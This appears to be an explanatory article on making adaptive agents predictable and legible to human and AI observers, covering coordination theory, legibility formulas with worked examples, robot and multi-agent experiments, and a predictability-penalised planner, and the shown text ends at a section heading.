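# Designing learning agents to be predictable: communicating intentions, reading signals and the limits of adaptation

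## Why adaptive agents are hard to predict

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. Warehouse robots, trading programs and people all fit this definition. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but many agents now learn one by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward that measures how well things went, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher rewards. More generally, adaptation is a change in an agent's policy, or in its choice among policies, in response to experience.

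Most agents share their surroundings with others, and what each should do often depends on what the others are about to do. An observer is a person or another agent trying to anticipate what an agent will do. The observer wants to know the agent's intention, which is the action, plan or goal it is currently set to carry out. Observers cannot see an intention directly, so they rely on signals, which are anything that helps them infer it. A signal is explicit if the agent sends it as a message and implicit if it is part of the agent's ordinary behaviour.

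### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each can move to its own left or its own right. They pass if both go left or both go right. If one goes left and the other right, they end up facing each other on the same side and have to stop. Each robot gets a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for stopping. Neither side is better in itself, so the robots only need to make the same choice. A convention is one of several equally good solutions that everyone expects everyone to follow, such as driving on the right.

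Prediction is easy when only one robot learns. If its partner goes right in eight meetings out of ten, whatever happens, the learner only needs to count how often the partner does so. After enough meetings, it has a good prediction model, which assigns probabilities to the partner's next move and puts "right" at about 0.8. The learner then goes right, because that earns 0.8 on average, while going left earns 0.2. Further meetings only make this estimate more accurate.

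Now both robots learn, using the same rule: each takes the side that would have worked last time. At the first meeting, one goes right and the other left, and they block each other. Left would have worked for the first robot and right for the second, so both switch and block each other again. This repeats for as long as both follow the rule. Each robot correctly learns what its partner did, but its partner also learns from the same meeting and behaves differently at the next one. Researchers call this non-stationarity, meaning that an agent's surroundings keep changing because the other agents in them are learning. This loop ends as soon as one robot switches less readily than the other, but the underlying problem is more general, because old data about a learning partner describe a policy that the partner may have dropped.

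People have the same problem. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the "Hallway Dance", in which two walkers step into each other's way, correct themselves, and do it again. The group's service robots at the University of Texas at Austin had a similar problem. In their most common conflict with people, the robot and the person stopped in front of each other when they could have passed.

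The dance is rare between people, and the group suspected that gaze was one reason. Two of the researchers walked towards strangers in a busy student building, sometimes looking where they meant to go and sometimes looking the opposite way, while a third recorded conflicts, meaning bumps, brushes and last-moment shifts. Conflicts occurred in 13 of 43 meetings (30%) when gaze matched direction and in 36 of 73 (49%) when it did not. The difference only just reaches statistical significance, and the two walkers knew which condition they were in. Still, the result fits the ordinary observation that people look ahead for their own safety and others read the look as an implicit signal of where they will walk.

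### What working together requires

Researchers who study how people work with automation described the general problem well before learning agents became common. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, road traffic and the coaching of football teams. They define a joint activity as one in which the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do, so two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are not engaged in one.

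Their account has four requirements. The parties need a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to work together and put in the effort that coordinating takes. They must be mutually predictable. They need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and keep repairing, so that when a relay runner says "stick", the next runner knows to put a hand back. They must also be directable, meaning each can alter what the others are doing when conditions change.

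A convoy of two cars shows how these requirements work together. Bob wants to get home from a party and does not know the way, so he will follow Alice, who does. If Alice has agreed to this, she slows down, stays out of gaps in the traffic that Bob could not also get through, and gives up a shorter but more complicated route. If Bob is unsure whether she has agreed, a few side streets may persuade him that she is lost, and he may turn off without telling her. The example matters for design partly because Alice has to drive worse by her own standards to be predictable. It also shows her doing her share of the work, since Klein and colleagues hold that each party has a responsibility to make its own actions predictable and do not leave this entirely to the observer.

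The same line of work produced a list of ten challenges in making automation act as a team member. Stefik (2024), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, reviewed the list twenty years later and judged that AI systems still did not meet the challenges. Three of them directly concern prediction.

The first requirement is mutual predictability, meaning that an agent should be reasonably predictable and reasonably able to predict its teammates. This rules out capricious behaviour and behaviour that nobody can observe.

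Another challenge is for agents to reveal their status and intentions. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014), a chapter of a US National Academies report that adopts the 2004 account, states that an agent's targets, states, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions should all be obvious to those who work with it. According to the chapter, this goes against common advice to developers to build automation that people barely notice.

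The remaining challenge is interpreting signals, which do nothing for coordination if the recipient misses them or cannot make sense of them. Klein and colleagues describe a military exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still radioed a member of his staff to point it out, because he could not tell from the display whether that person had noticed it. Machines had even more difficulty, since few agents of the time could infer anything from a human partner's pauses or quickening pace. Klein and colleagues expected this imbalance between people and machines to keep the design of mixed teams difficult.

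The standard example of a failure comes from the airliner cockpit. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, used surveys, incident reports and flight simulations to study how pilots worked with automated flight systems. Pilots asked what the system was doing, what it would do next and how they had got into a particular mode. A surprise typically began with a small mismatch, when a pilot entered something while the system was in a different mode from the one they had in mind, or when the system changed mode by itself in response to its sensors. From then on, the crew's understanding of the system increasingly differed from its actual settings.

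Crews generally discovered the gap when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent, rather than from their displays. By then there might be little time left to recover. Most such episodes ended harmlessly, though a few contributed to accidents. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the system acted without having just been instructed to, when the crew's understanding of it was incomplete, and when it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

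Those flight systems did not learn. Their logic was fixed, so an engineer with the manual and enough time could have worked out every mode change in advance. Adaptation is therefore only one source of unpredictability, since a fixed policy with many branches and poor feedback can confuse an observer just as much.

### The case against adaptability

Learning seems bound to make matters worse, and Klein and colleagues state flatly that making machine agents more adaptable also makes them less predictable. The National Academies chapter words it more cautiously, as a risk. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

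1. To coordinate, each party must be able to predict with reasonable accuracy what the others will do.
2. An observer predicts an agent largely from experience of how that agent has behaved before.
3. When an agent adapts, its policy changes, and its earlier behaviour becomes a worse guide to its later behaviour.
4. The observer does not find out about the change in time, because the agent gives no clear signal of it or because the observer cannot interpret the signal.
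5. Therefore a more adaptable agent is a less predictable one, and coordination with it suffers.
6. People who find an agent's adaptations confusing also become reluctant to adapt their own behaviour to it.

Klein and colleagues assert outright the need for prediction, the loss of predictability and the reluctance of operators. Their argument depends on the steps that connect these claims. As support, they cite "adjustable autonomy", an approach in which software loosens or tightens the limits on its own freedom to act as circumstances change, with no person involved. This example illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large the loss of predictability is or how often it occurs.

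Each of the intermediate steps can fail. Adaptation doesn't make past behaviour a worse guide if it moves an agent's policy towards what people already expect. For example, a corridor robot that begins by going left and keeps blocking pedestrians who go right becomes easier for them to predict once it learns to go right as well. The claim that observers rely on past behaviour is also only partly true, since someone who knows an agent's goal can often predict what it will do in a situation that neither has met before. Good signals would defeat the fourth premise, because a robot that announces its change of side need not surprise anyone. The sixth premise is a claim about human psychology, which only experiments with people can settle. If it holds, an operator may adapt less to an agent that adapts to them.

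### Predictable to whom, about what, and how far ahead

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "predictability", which means how closely an agent's behaviour matches what a given observer expects, and so depends on the observer. Stefik notes that football players want their teammates, but not their opponents, to know what they will do. Before a play, the quarterback calls out a string of numbers that his teammates can use to time their moves without the opponents learning anything from it.

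In an experiment by Hart and colleagues, a robot's predictability also depended on what people expected. They deliberately built the robot to always move into the left-hand lane, and to do so late, when the person approaching had little time to react. Anyone who knew this rule could have predicted the robot perfectly. But in preliminary tests the robot came into conflict with the pedestrian every time, because people in North America usually pass on the right.

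*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as a research field of its own, defines a system's unpredictability relative to the available predictors. It is the error that remains when the best predictor in a stated class works within a stated budget of data and computing power. The paper gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average success rate of 62.5%. One system's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows that can judge a trip in advance. Two others fail according to both bends and fog, so a predictor needs to know about both. For another two, neither fact helps much. Some error can't be removed by any predictor. If a corridor robot chooses at random and goes right with probability 0.7, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its squared error still averages 0.21.

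It matters just as much whether the observer is trying to predict the agent's next action, its plan or the outcome, because adaptation may make one of these easier to predict and another harder. A taxi driver who reroutes around every traffic jam takes a route that is hard to predict but arrives at a predictable time, while a driver who always takes the usual route has a less predictable arrival time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* deals almost entirely with outcomes such as success and safety, partly because people often want AI systems to produce things they could not have foreseen. A company that asks for a marketing speech may hope for surprising sentences but still want to know beforehand that the speech will contain nothing offensive. A person facing the delivery robot in the corridor, however, needs to know which way it will turn and does not much care whether the parcel arrives.

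Bob, in the convoy, only needs to know Alice's next turn a few seconds ahead, but someone who works with the same agent every day needs to know whether it will behave the same way next month. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these short-term and long-term problems in current AI systems. Within a single task, the course of action is uncertain because the agent revises its plan as it goes. Between tasks, the policy itself may change when the developer updates the model, someone edits its instructions, it gains access to new tools, or its memory of earlier conversations alters its priorities. The user may notice none of this and still think of it as the same agent. The paper is a conceptual commentary and does not measure how often such changes disrupt joint work, but the changes it lists are routine in products people now use.

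### Teams of language-model agents

Those products are mostly language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions and can use tools and send messages. By 2026 such agents often worked in groups. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools to message one another, and that 10,000 agents worked together on one mathematics problem.

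Agents with different users or separate tasks have had more trouble. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and a defined reply, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same software. Pairs of the leading models of the time succeeded about half as often as a single agent doing both jobs. Some pairs failed because an agent misjudged its partner's plans or didn't do what it had promised.

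Newer models have since surpassed those, but designers are still working on the same faults. *AECP* (2026), published in October, is a communication protocol for teams of coding agents that checks what each agent has built against the commitments it put on record. In *Worse Together*, published in November, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models from three developers on everyday shared tasks, such as a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

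## Predictable behaviour and legible behaviour

An observer can learn a good deal about an agent by watching it, even without exchanging messages. The most exact account of how this works comes from research on robot arms. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, consider a robot and a person clearing a table together. When two objects are left and the robot reaches for one, the person should take the other, so the person benefits from knowing early which one the robot will take.

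People watching a robot reach for one of two bottles can make two kinds of inference. If they already know that it wants the bottle on the right, they can infer the action, and will probably expect the hand to go straight to that bottle. Motion is predictable if it matches this expectation. Observers who do not know the goal can infer it from the action. If they see the hand veer to the right, for example, they can infer that the robot is probably reaching for the right-hand bottle. Motion is legible if it lets an observer make this second inference correctly, quickly and with confidence.

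The word "legible" comes from handwriting, which also shows how legible behaviour differs from predictable behaviour. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, and a friend who opened it would expect that. When they write for someone else, they take more care to make it easier to read, but this is not how they normally write.

Predictable motion is legible when only one goal could explain what the robot is doing, but earlier work in robotics often assumed that it was always legible. If two objects are close together, the direct path to one starts out much like the direct path to the other, so an observer who sees exactly the motion they expected still can't tell at first which object the robot is heading for.

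### How to score a path

Both definitions need a model of what the observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect an agent to act efficiently towards its goal, which psychologists call the principle of rational action. A cost function, C, defines "efficient" by giving every path a number, such as its length. The observer expects the path with the lowest cost, and the predictability score of any path is

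predictability = exp(−C)

where exp(−C) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −C. Each additional unit of cost divides the score by 2.718. A path slightly longer than the best one is still fairly predictable, while the score of a much longer one is close to zero.

For legibility, the observer has to compare the possible goals. Suppose the robot has moved from its start, S, to its present position, Q. The probability that the observer now gives to a goal G is

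P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G))

Here P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G beforehand, and C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far. V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of getting to G from the present position, and V(S, G) is the lowest cost from the start. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The formula combines Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, with the assumption that a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises. As a simplification, it counts only the lowest-cost route the robot could still take from Q, although an observer should consider all of them.

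The observer works out how much of a detour the robot has made if it is heading for G. The larger the detour, the less likely G becomes. A path's legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with early moments counting for more because any path makes its goal obvious near the end.

### A robot with two possible goals

A robot stands at the point (0, 0) on a floor plan. It could be going to A, at (8, 6), or to B, at (8, −6), each 10 units away. The observer considers them equally likely and expects a short path, judging paths only by their length. The robot is in fact going to A.

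Suppose the agent first travels 2 units straight towards A. It has 8 units left, so its path to A would total 10 units, with no detour. If it were going to B, it would still have 9.63 units to go, for a total of 11.63 and a detour of 1.63. A therefore gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and B gets exp(−1.63) = 0.195, so the observer gives A a probability of 1 ÷ 1.195, or about 0.84.

Now suppose the robot first moves 2 units straight up, away from B. From there A is 8.94 units away and B is 11.31, so the detours are 0.94 and 3.31. The weights fall to 0.389 and 0.036, and A's probability is about 0.91. The move is informative because it lengthens the route to B much more than the route to A. However, the path to A is now 0.94 units longer than the direct path, and its predictability score is only 39% as high.

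| Start of the path | Observer's belief in A | Extra length of the whole path | Predictability score compared with the direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units straight towards A | 0.84 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 units straight up | 0.91 | 0.94 | 39% |
| 6 units straight towards A | 0.998 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 units straight up | 0.998 | 4 | 1.8% |

After 6 units, the observer is equally sure of the goal with or without the exaggerated start. The exaggeration makes the goal clear sooner, so it only helps a person who has to act before then.

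### Tests with people watching

Dragan and Srinivasa compared a predictable and a legible reach in an online experiment with 432 people. The target was one of two objects standing close together, and the character reaching for it was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot named HERB or a human. Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched a video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the reach matched their drawing. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

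The predictable reach matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The legible reach scored higher for quick and correct guesses (6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would score about 2.5). Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation between answers. The result for predictability was clear only for the dot. For the human character, the article reports a difference but gives a p-value of 0.28, so either the p-value is a misprint or the difference was not statistically significant. For HERB, people found the legible reach at least as predictable as the direct one.

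### How much exaggeration people can follow

The formula doesn't limit the detour. The path already travelled is the same length whichever goal the robot is heading for, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals. Only the remaining distances count, and the further up the robot goes, the more the distance to B exceeds the distance to A. After 12 units straight up, the path to A is more than twice as long as it needs to be, and the calculated belief in A is still rising slowly. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the same can happen with their cost function, which adds up squared speeds. A program that keeps adjusting a path to raise its legibility score can make the motion arbitrarily unpredictable.

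If the path becomes strange enough, real observers stop choosing between A and B and may conclude that the robot is broken or is going somewhere else. The proposed remedy is a "trust region", which admits only paths whose total cost is at most some bound, β. In the two-goal example, a bound of 11 allows the path that starts by moving 2 units upwards, which costs 10.94, and excludes the one that starts by moving 6 units upwards, which costs 14.

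Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), ran an experiment to find the best bound. They recruited 320 people online to watch a video of a dot moving slowly towards one of two goals and stop it once they felt sure which goal the dot was heading for. The seven versions ranged from the most predictable path to one with a bound of 320. Every version with a bound of 20 or more did better than the predictable path, and a bound of 40 did best.

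Contrary to expectation, scores did not drop significantly beyond that point. With very large bounds, people either guessed at once or waited until the end, so the measure missed any confusion in the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the motion and then guessed the goal. They were more confident and more often right with a bound of 40 than at either extreme. At 320, they also believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal.

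These studies support the idea that legibility needs some unpredictability, but that too much confuses people. The figure of 40 applies only to that scene and cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa list the choice of bound in other situations as an open problem.

### Tests with people working alongside a robot

Because working with a machine is harder than watching a video, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot for *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the person could start as soon as they worked out which cup was coming. In the test order, the two remaining cups stood close together.

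Each person worked with predictable, legible and "functional" motion. Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. Common planning programs produce it by linking randomly sampled arm positions, which can make the arm twist and wander.

The main measure was coordination time, from the robot's first movement until the person named the right colour or reached for it. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. Functional motion led to much longer coordination times than either. That comparison is somewhat unfair to functional motion, since the researchers generated several functional paths and deliberately used the least legible one. When the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory implies.

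The gain in total task time was smaller and not statistically significant. Some people guessed the cup early but then paused to look back at the robot and check. Still, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible motion overall.

Unexpectedly, participants' ratings of predictability and legibility in the questionnaires had a correlation of 0.91. Some participants called the legible reach "direct" or "efficient", and some mistakenly said that the predictable reach had started towards the wrong cup. In an online follow-up, 16 people chose which video better matched the motion they had imagined, without having to guess a goal. They chose the predictable reach about 70% of the time. People who need to work out a robot's goal apparently tend to remember whichever motion helped them as the one they expected. A survey that asks users whether a robot was "predictable" may therefore be measuring its legibility.

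### When none of the observer's explanations fits

The participants who thought the dot was heading for neither goal were considering a hypothesis that the formula leaves out. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) add it in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. In their account, the observer holds several models of the agent, each a guess about its goals, abilities and costs, but also allows that all of them may be wrong. They represent this possibility as an agent acting at random, which gives every behaviour the same small likelihood.

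Behaviour can also be explicable, meaning that it fits at least one model the observer already holds, so the observer has no reason to think "something else is going on". Explicable behaviour does not have to reveal which model is right.

Suppose we add the extra hypothesis to the two-goal example and always give it a weight of 0.05, where a direct path to a goal has a weight of 1. After 2 units straight towards A, the observer gives A a probability of 0.80. After 2 units straight up, A gets 0.82, so exaggerating has lost most of its advantage over moving directly. After 6 units straight up, A gets only 0.27, and the observer is 73% sure that the robot is doing something else. Strong exaggeration now lowers the observer's confidence in A, even without a limit set by hand. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable behaviour is also illegible. However, the designer needs to know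 how likely the observer thought the extra hypothesis was at the start.

They illustrate the differences with an office robot that can only move down, left or right and can't revisit a square. The floor manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail.

- A route that is efficient for both errands is explicable but not legible, because the manager can't tell which errand it is.
- A route that is efficient only for the coffee is both explicable and legible.
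- A route that leaves only one possible way to continue lets the manager forecast every remaining step, even if it suits neither errand and she has no idea what the robot is delivering.
- A very roundabout route that rules out the mail counts as highly legible under the older formula, but it mostly makes the manager doubt that she understands the robot.

Sreedharan and colleagues use "predictability" for the third case, where an observer who has seen the start of a behaviour can guess the rest. Dragan and Srinivasa use the word for behaviour that matches what an observer expects, given the goal. This is close to what Sreedharan and colleagues call explicability. If the observer has only one model of the agent, their explicability score reduces to the same exponential function of cost that Dragan and Srinivasa use, up to a scaling constant.

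Explicable behaviour can also mislead. If none of the manager's models of the robot is correct, the robot reinforces her mistake by acting as she expects. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. They also suggest that people may tolerate odd behaviour better if they know the agent is trying to communicate through it, because this gives them a harmless explanation for the detour.

### Observers who see only part of the behaviour

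*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that the observer sees every step. Its agent moves through a simulated maze in which only some cells are visible to the observer. The agent has access to what the observer has seen, calculates what the observer must now believe, and chooses its actions to improve that belief.

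At each step, the agent receives a penalty that depends on the property the designer wants. For legibility, the penalty is larger the further the observer's belief is from certainty about the true goal. For explicability, it is the probability the observer assigns to the agent behaving randomly. For predictability, it is the probability that the observer's best guess about the next action, or the next cell, is wrong.

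The observer-aware agent did better than an agent that took the most efficient route. Its total legibility penalty was 3.59 against 4.12 in one maze, and its penalty for unpredictable positions was 2.46 against 8.40. This is unsurprising, because the agent was optimising the measure used to compare them, so the routes it chose are more informative than its scores.

In one maze, the agent had three possible goals and an observer could see it only in a single row of cells. To signal the left-hand goal, the agent went to the leftmost visible cell, stepped out of view and came back several times before moving on. In another maze, the observer noticed the agent in a visible cell only half the time, and the agent took a longer route with more visible cells.

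When the agent was rewarded only for predictable actions, with no penalty for taking time, it never reached its goal. It stayed out of sight and repeatedly chose "down", while the observer, which placed it somewhere else in the maze, correctly predicted "down" every time. A small penalty for each step solved the problem. The observer in these experiments was a calculation, and a real person might well find an agent that keeps moving in and out of a doorway more puzzling than informative.

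### Legible leaders in teams

A legible agent accepts a less efficient path so that others can tell where it is going and act sooner. This is worthwhile if the team as a whole benefits. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which two agents have to meet at one of several exits, and only the leader knows which. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell which of two exits it is heading for during the first five steps and has to trail behind, so the pair need 18 moves. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can cut across, and they need 16.

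Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. Their leader knew the order in which the team had to complete its tasks, and the follower had to infer each task from the leader's actions. The leader had learned to maximise the ordinary task reward in one condition and a legible reward in the other. The legible reward is higher for actions that distinguish the current task from the alternatives. The follower was the same kind of agent in both conditions.

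In a foraging game, the two agents had to collect six food items, each of which required both of them to be present. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations on each of seven grids, from 5×5 to 20×20 squares. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps than teams without one on five of the grids and did about equally well on the other two. Their followers also identified the next item between half a step and a full step sooner on the smaller grids, though the 5×5 result was not quite significant. On the three largest grids, they identified it about 8 to 17 steps sooner, because more space gave the leader more ways to make its goal clear.

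The pattern reversed in a pursuit game, where two hunters had to catch seven prey that always fled. On a 10×10 grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 90 steps and the others about 113. On the two larger grids, the two kinds of team did not differ significantly, needing about 135 steps on one grid and 315 on the other. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader's detour on a large grid gives the prey time to escape or bunch together, which cancels out the benefit to the follower. They propose that a leader should switch between legible and efficient behaviour as the situation changes.

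Methods for training such agents differ in what they reward. Information-gain legibility, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues build on, gives the agent extra reward for reducing the entropy of the observer's belief. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. If an observer starts undecided between two goals and becomes 90% sure of one, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, whether or not that goal is the true one. Liu and colleagues instead reward the agent for bringing the belief closer to the true goal. One common measure of that distance is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true goal. If the observer becomes 90% sure of the wrong goal, this distance rises from 1 bit to 3.3, so the agent loses reward.

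Many learning agents run indefinitely, so they have no final goal for an observer to guess. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) instead measures legibility with respect to areas where the agent collects reward, and adds it to an ordinary learning method as a second objective. With a moderate weight on legibility, the agent became easier to read without losing reward. In a related experiment, *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) reports that legibility rose to as much as 1.7 times that of a purely reward-maximising policy as the weight increased.

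### Legible about what?

The robot in these studies makes its destination clear, but in a corridor the passing side matters more. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared signalling a destination with signalling a passing side. Forty-five people walked back and forth in a mock corridor 2 metres wide while a wheeled robot came towards them under five control methods. One method made the robot's destination legible and another ignored legibility. The other three signalled a passing side, which was either fixed at random or chosen in response to the person's movements.

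Goyal and colleagues measured how long before the closest approach the two were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance. This was between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds with the signalled sides, 0.28 seconds without legibility, and 0.08 seconds with a legible destination, which is statistically no better than without legibility. A legible destination doesn't help because the direct path to one end of a corridor could hardly be a path to the other end. Predictable and legible motion are therefore the same here, and the robot drives down the middle.

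The methods that adapted their side to the person were also rated most competent, at about 5.7 on a nine-point scale, against 5.05 for a fixed random side and 4.62 for the legible destination. People in this study did not mind the robot changing its intended side during an encounter, presumably because it changed to suit their needs. In a second study, another 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. The adaptive signals still resolved conflicts earlier, but people's ratings no longer differed between methods.

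The experiment can't fully separate the effect of information from that of courtesy, since a robot that moves aside early also gets out of the way. The robot did between 18% and 23% of the avoiding when it signalled a side and 9% when it signalled its destination. Participants also did not differ in how well they said they could tell where the robot wanted to go. But signalling a randomly chosen side worked better than no signal, even though that side went against the local convention in about half of the encounters, so following the convention can't be the whole explanation.

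In one form of shared control, a person steers a robot arm while software guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) makes the arm's motion reveal the software's current guess, so that users can stop steering once they see that it is correct. This reduced users' effort by 27% in a study with a physical robot and by 47% in simulation.

### Whose expectations?

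Every score above depends on C, the cost that the observer expects the agent to minimise, and designers usually have to guess it. When the guess failed for HERB, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without a technical background how they thought the robot would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One person expected the hand to come in from the side because it was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another expected the same approach because a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected stiff movements, one joint at a time. Of the other two, one thought that HERB would grasp the bottle from above, and one thought that it would push against the other object for support. Five people are too few to show how common each expectation is, but their answers cast doubt on using a single cost function for everyone.

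The two-goal example shows how much a wrong guess can matter. An observer who expects the robot to move along one axis at a time, as on a street grid, would see 2 units straight up as a perfectly efficient start towards A, but as a detour that adds 4 units to the route to B. She would give A a probability of 0.98, and the move that seemed to sacrifice predictability would not reduce it for her.

Another observer measures distance in the ordinary way but thinks that the robot might also be going to a charging point at (0, 8), directly above it. After the same upward move, he gives the charging point a probability of 0.70 and A 0.27. If the robot had gone straight towards A, he would have given A 0.64. A designer who did not know about the charging point might therefore choose the upward move to make the robot more legible, and would make it less legible to this observer.

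How people weigh a detour is also uncertain. In Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, one extra unit of cost counts the same on a short trip as on a long one. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions, so one extra unit counts for less on a long trip. Their method works for plans made of separate steps. They found that making plans more legible generally made them less efficient, and that legibility could be improved much less in some tasks than in others.

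Persiani and Hellström also argue that the robot should calculate legibility using the observer's model of the robot, which may differ from how the robot really works. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* similarly lets the designer specify that the observer assumes a different reward from the agent's own. Both methods take the observer's expectations as an input, so those expectations must come from elsewhere.

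Newer systems learn to produce legible motion using diffusion models, the type of model behind many AI image generators. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) trains one to generate motion in either a predictable or a legible style, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a continuous control for the degree of legibility. The 2025 system still uses a formula to score how informative paths are, and its experiments used only simulated reaching tasks, so it has not been tested with human observers, who have their own expectations.

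Dragan and Srinivasa see two ways to close the gap. The robot could learn C from the observer, for example by having them demonstrate how it should move, although this is difficult for arms with many joints. Or people could get used to the robot. In preliminary tests, familiarity helped people anticipate motion that already looked fairly natural, but helped much less with stranger motion. Dragan and Srinivasa consider the two approaches complementary, but using both at once would create the same non-stationarity as between the two learning robots in the corridor.

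## Planning and training agents to match expectations

Many robots already use a prediction model to forecast where the people and vehicles around them will go. Applying the same model to the robot itself can give an estimate of what those people and vehicles expect it to do, so designers do not always have to guess. *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) makes this estimate part of how a robot plans.

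In principle, a robot could work out the best joint plan for everyone in the scene, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Many systems therefore predict the paths of the other agents first, then look for an efficient path that avoids them. This is fast, but it ignores that the others are also predicting what the robot will do. If the robot avoids them in a way they did not expect, they change course, its predictions turn out wrong, and it has to plan again.

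The method adds a penalty to this routine, which then works as follows:

1. The prediction model takes the recent movements of all the agents, including the robot, and forecasts a range of paths for each.
2. The planner generates many candidate paths for the robot by making random changes to its current plan.
3. Each candidate gets an ordinary cost, for example for slow progress or sharp steering, and has to keep the risk of a collision below a set limit.
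4. Each candidate also gets a penalty for departing from what the model forecast for the robot. A number called lambda (λ) sets the weight of this penalty.
5. The planner averages the candidates, with the cheapest counting most. The robot starts to carry out the result, and the routine begins again.

With λ at zero, this is an ordinary planner. The penalty has less weight at later steps of the plan, since the others will have updated their forecasts by then. In one experiment, each step had 60% of the weight of the one before it, so the sixth step had 8% of the weight of the first.

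### The size of the penalty

The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let q(x) be the probability that the robot's plan gives to a path x, and p(x) the probability that the prediction model gives to it. Then

KL(q‖p) = the sum over all paths x of q(x) × ln(q(x) ÷ p(x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when plan and prediction are identical, and it grows as the plan puts more weight on paths that the model considers unlikely. If the robot is certain to take one path, the formula reduces to −ln p(x). Doing something that the model gave a probability of 0.7 then costs 0.36, while doing something it gave a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

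Chiva Gil and colleagues derive this penalty from a quantity that control theorists call free energy. If S(x) is the ordinary cost of a path, the free energy of a prediction is

F = −λ × ln( average over p of exp(−S(x)/λ) )

The average runs over paths drawn from the prediction. F is low when the prediction gives a lot of probability to cheap paths, meaning that the others expect the robot to do something that also suits it. But the robot chooses its plan and not the prediction, so the next step rewrites the average as one over paths drawn from the plan. This requires multiplying each term by p(x)/q(x), to correct for drawing from q:

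F = −λ × ln( average over q of exp(−S(x)/λ) × p(x)/q(x) )

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The average of 1 and 9 is 5, for example, and ln 5 is 1.61, while the average of ln 1 and ln 9 is only 1.10. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore makes it smaller or leaves it the same, and because of the minus sign in front, the whole expression becomes larger or stays the same:

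F ≤ −λ × average over q of ( −S(x)/λ + ln(p(x)/q(x)) )

Multiplying out gives

F ≤ (average over q of S(x)) + λ × KL(q‖p)

The planner tries to minimize the right-hand side, which is the expected cost of the plan plus the weighted penalty. Because this is an upper limit on the free energy F, F is at most the value the planner reaches. The derivation explains the form of the penalty but not how large λ should be. Chiva Gil and colleagues recommend finding λ by trial, because a suitable value depends on the scale of the ordinary costs.

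### How much cost is conformity worth?

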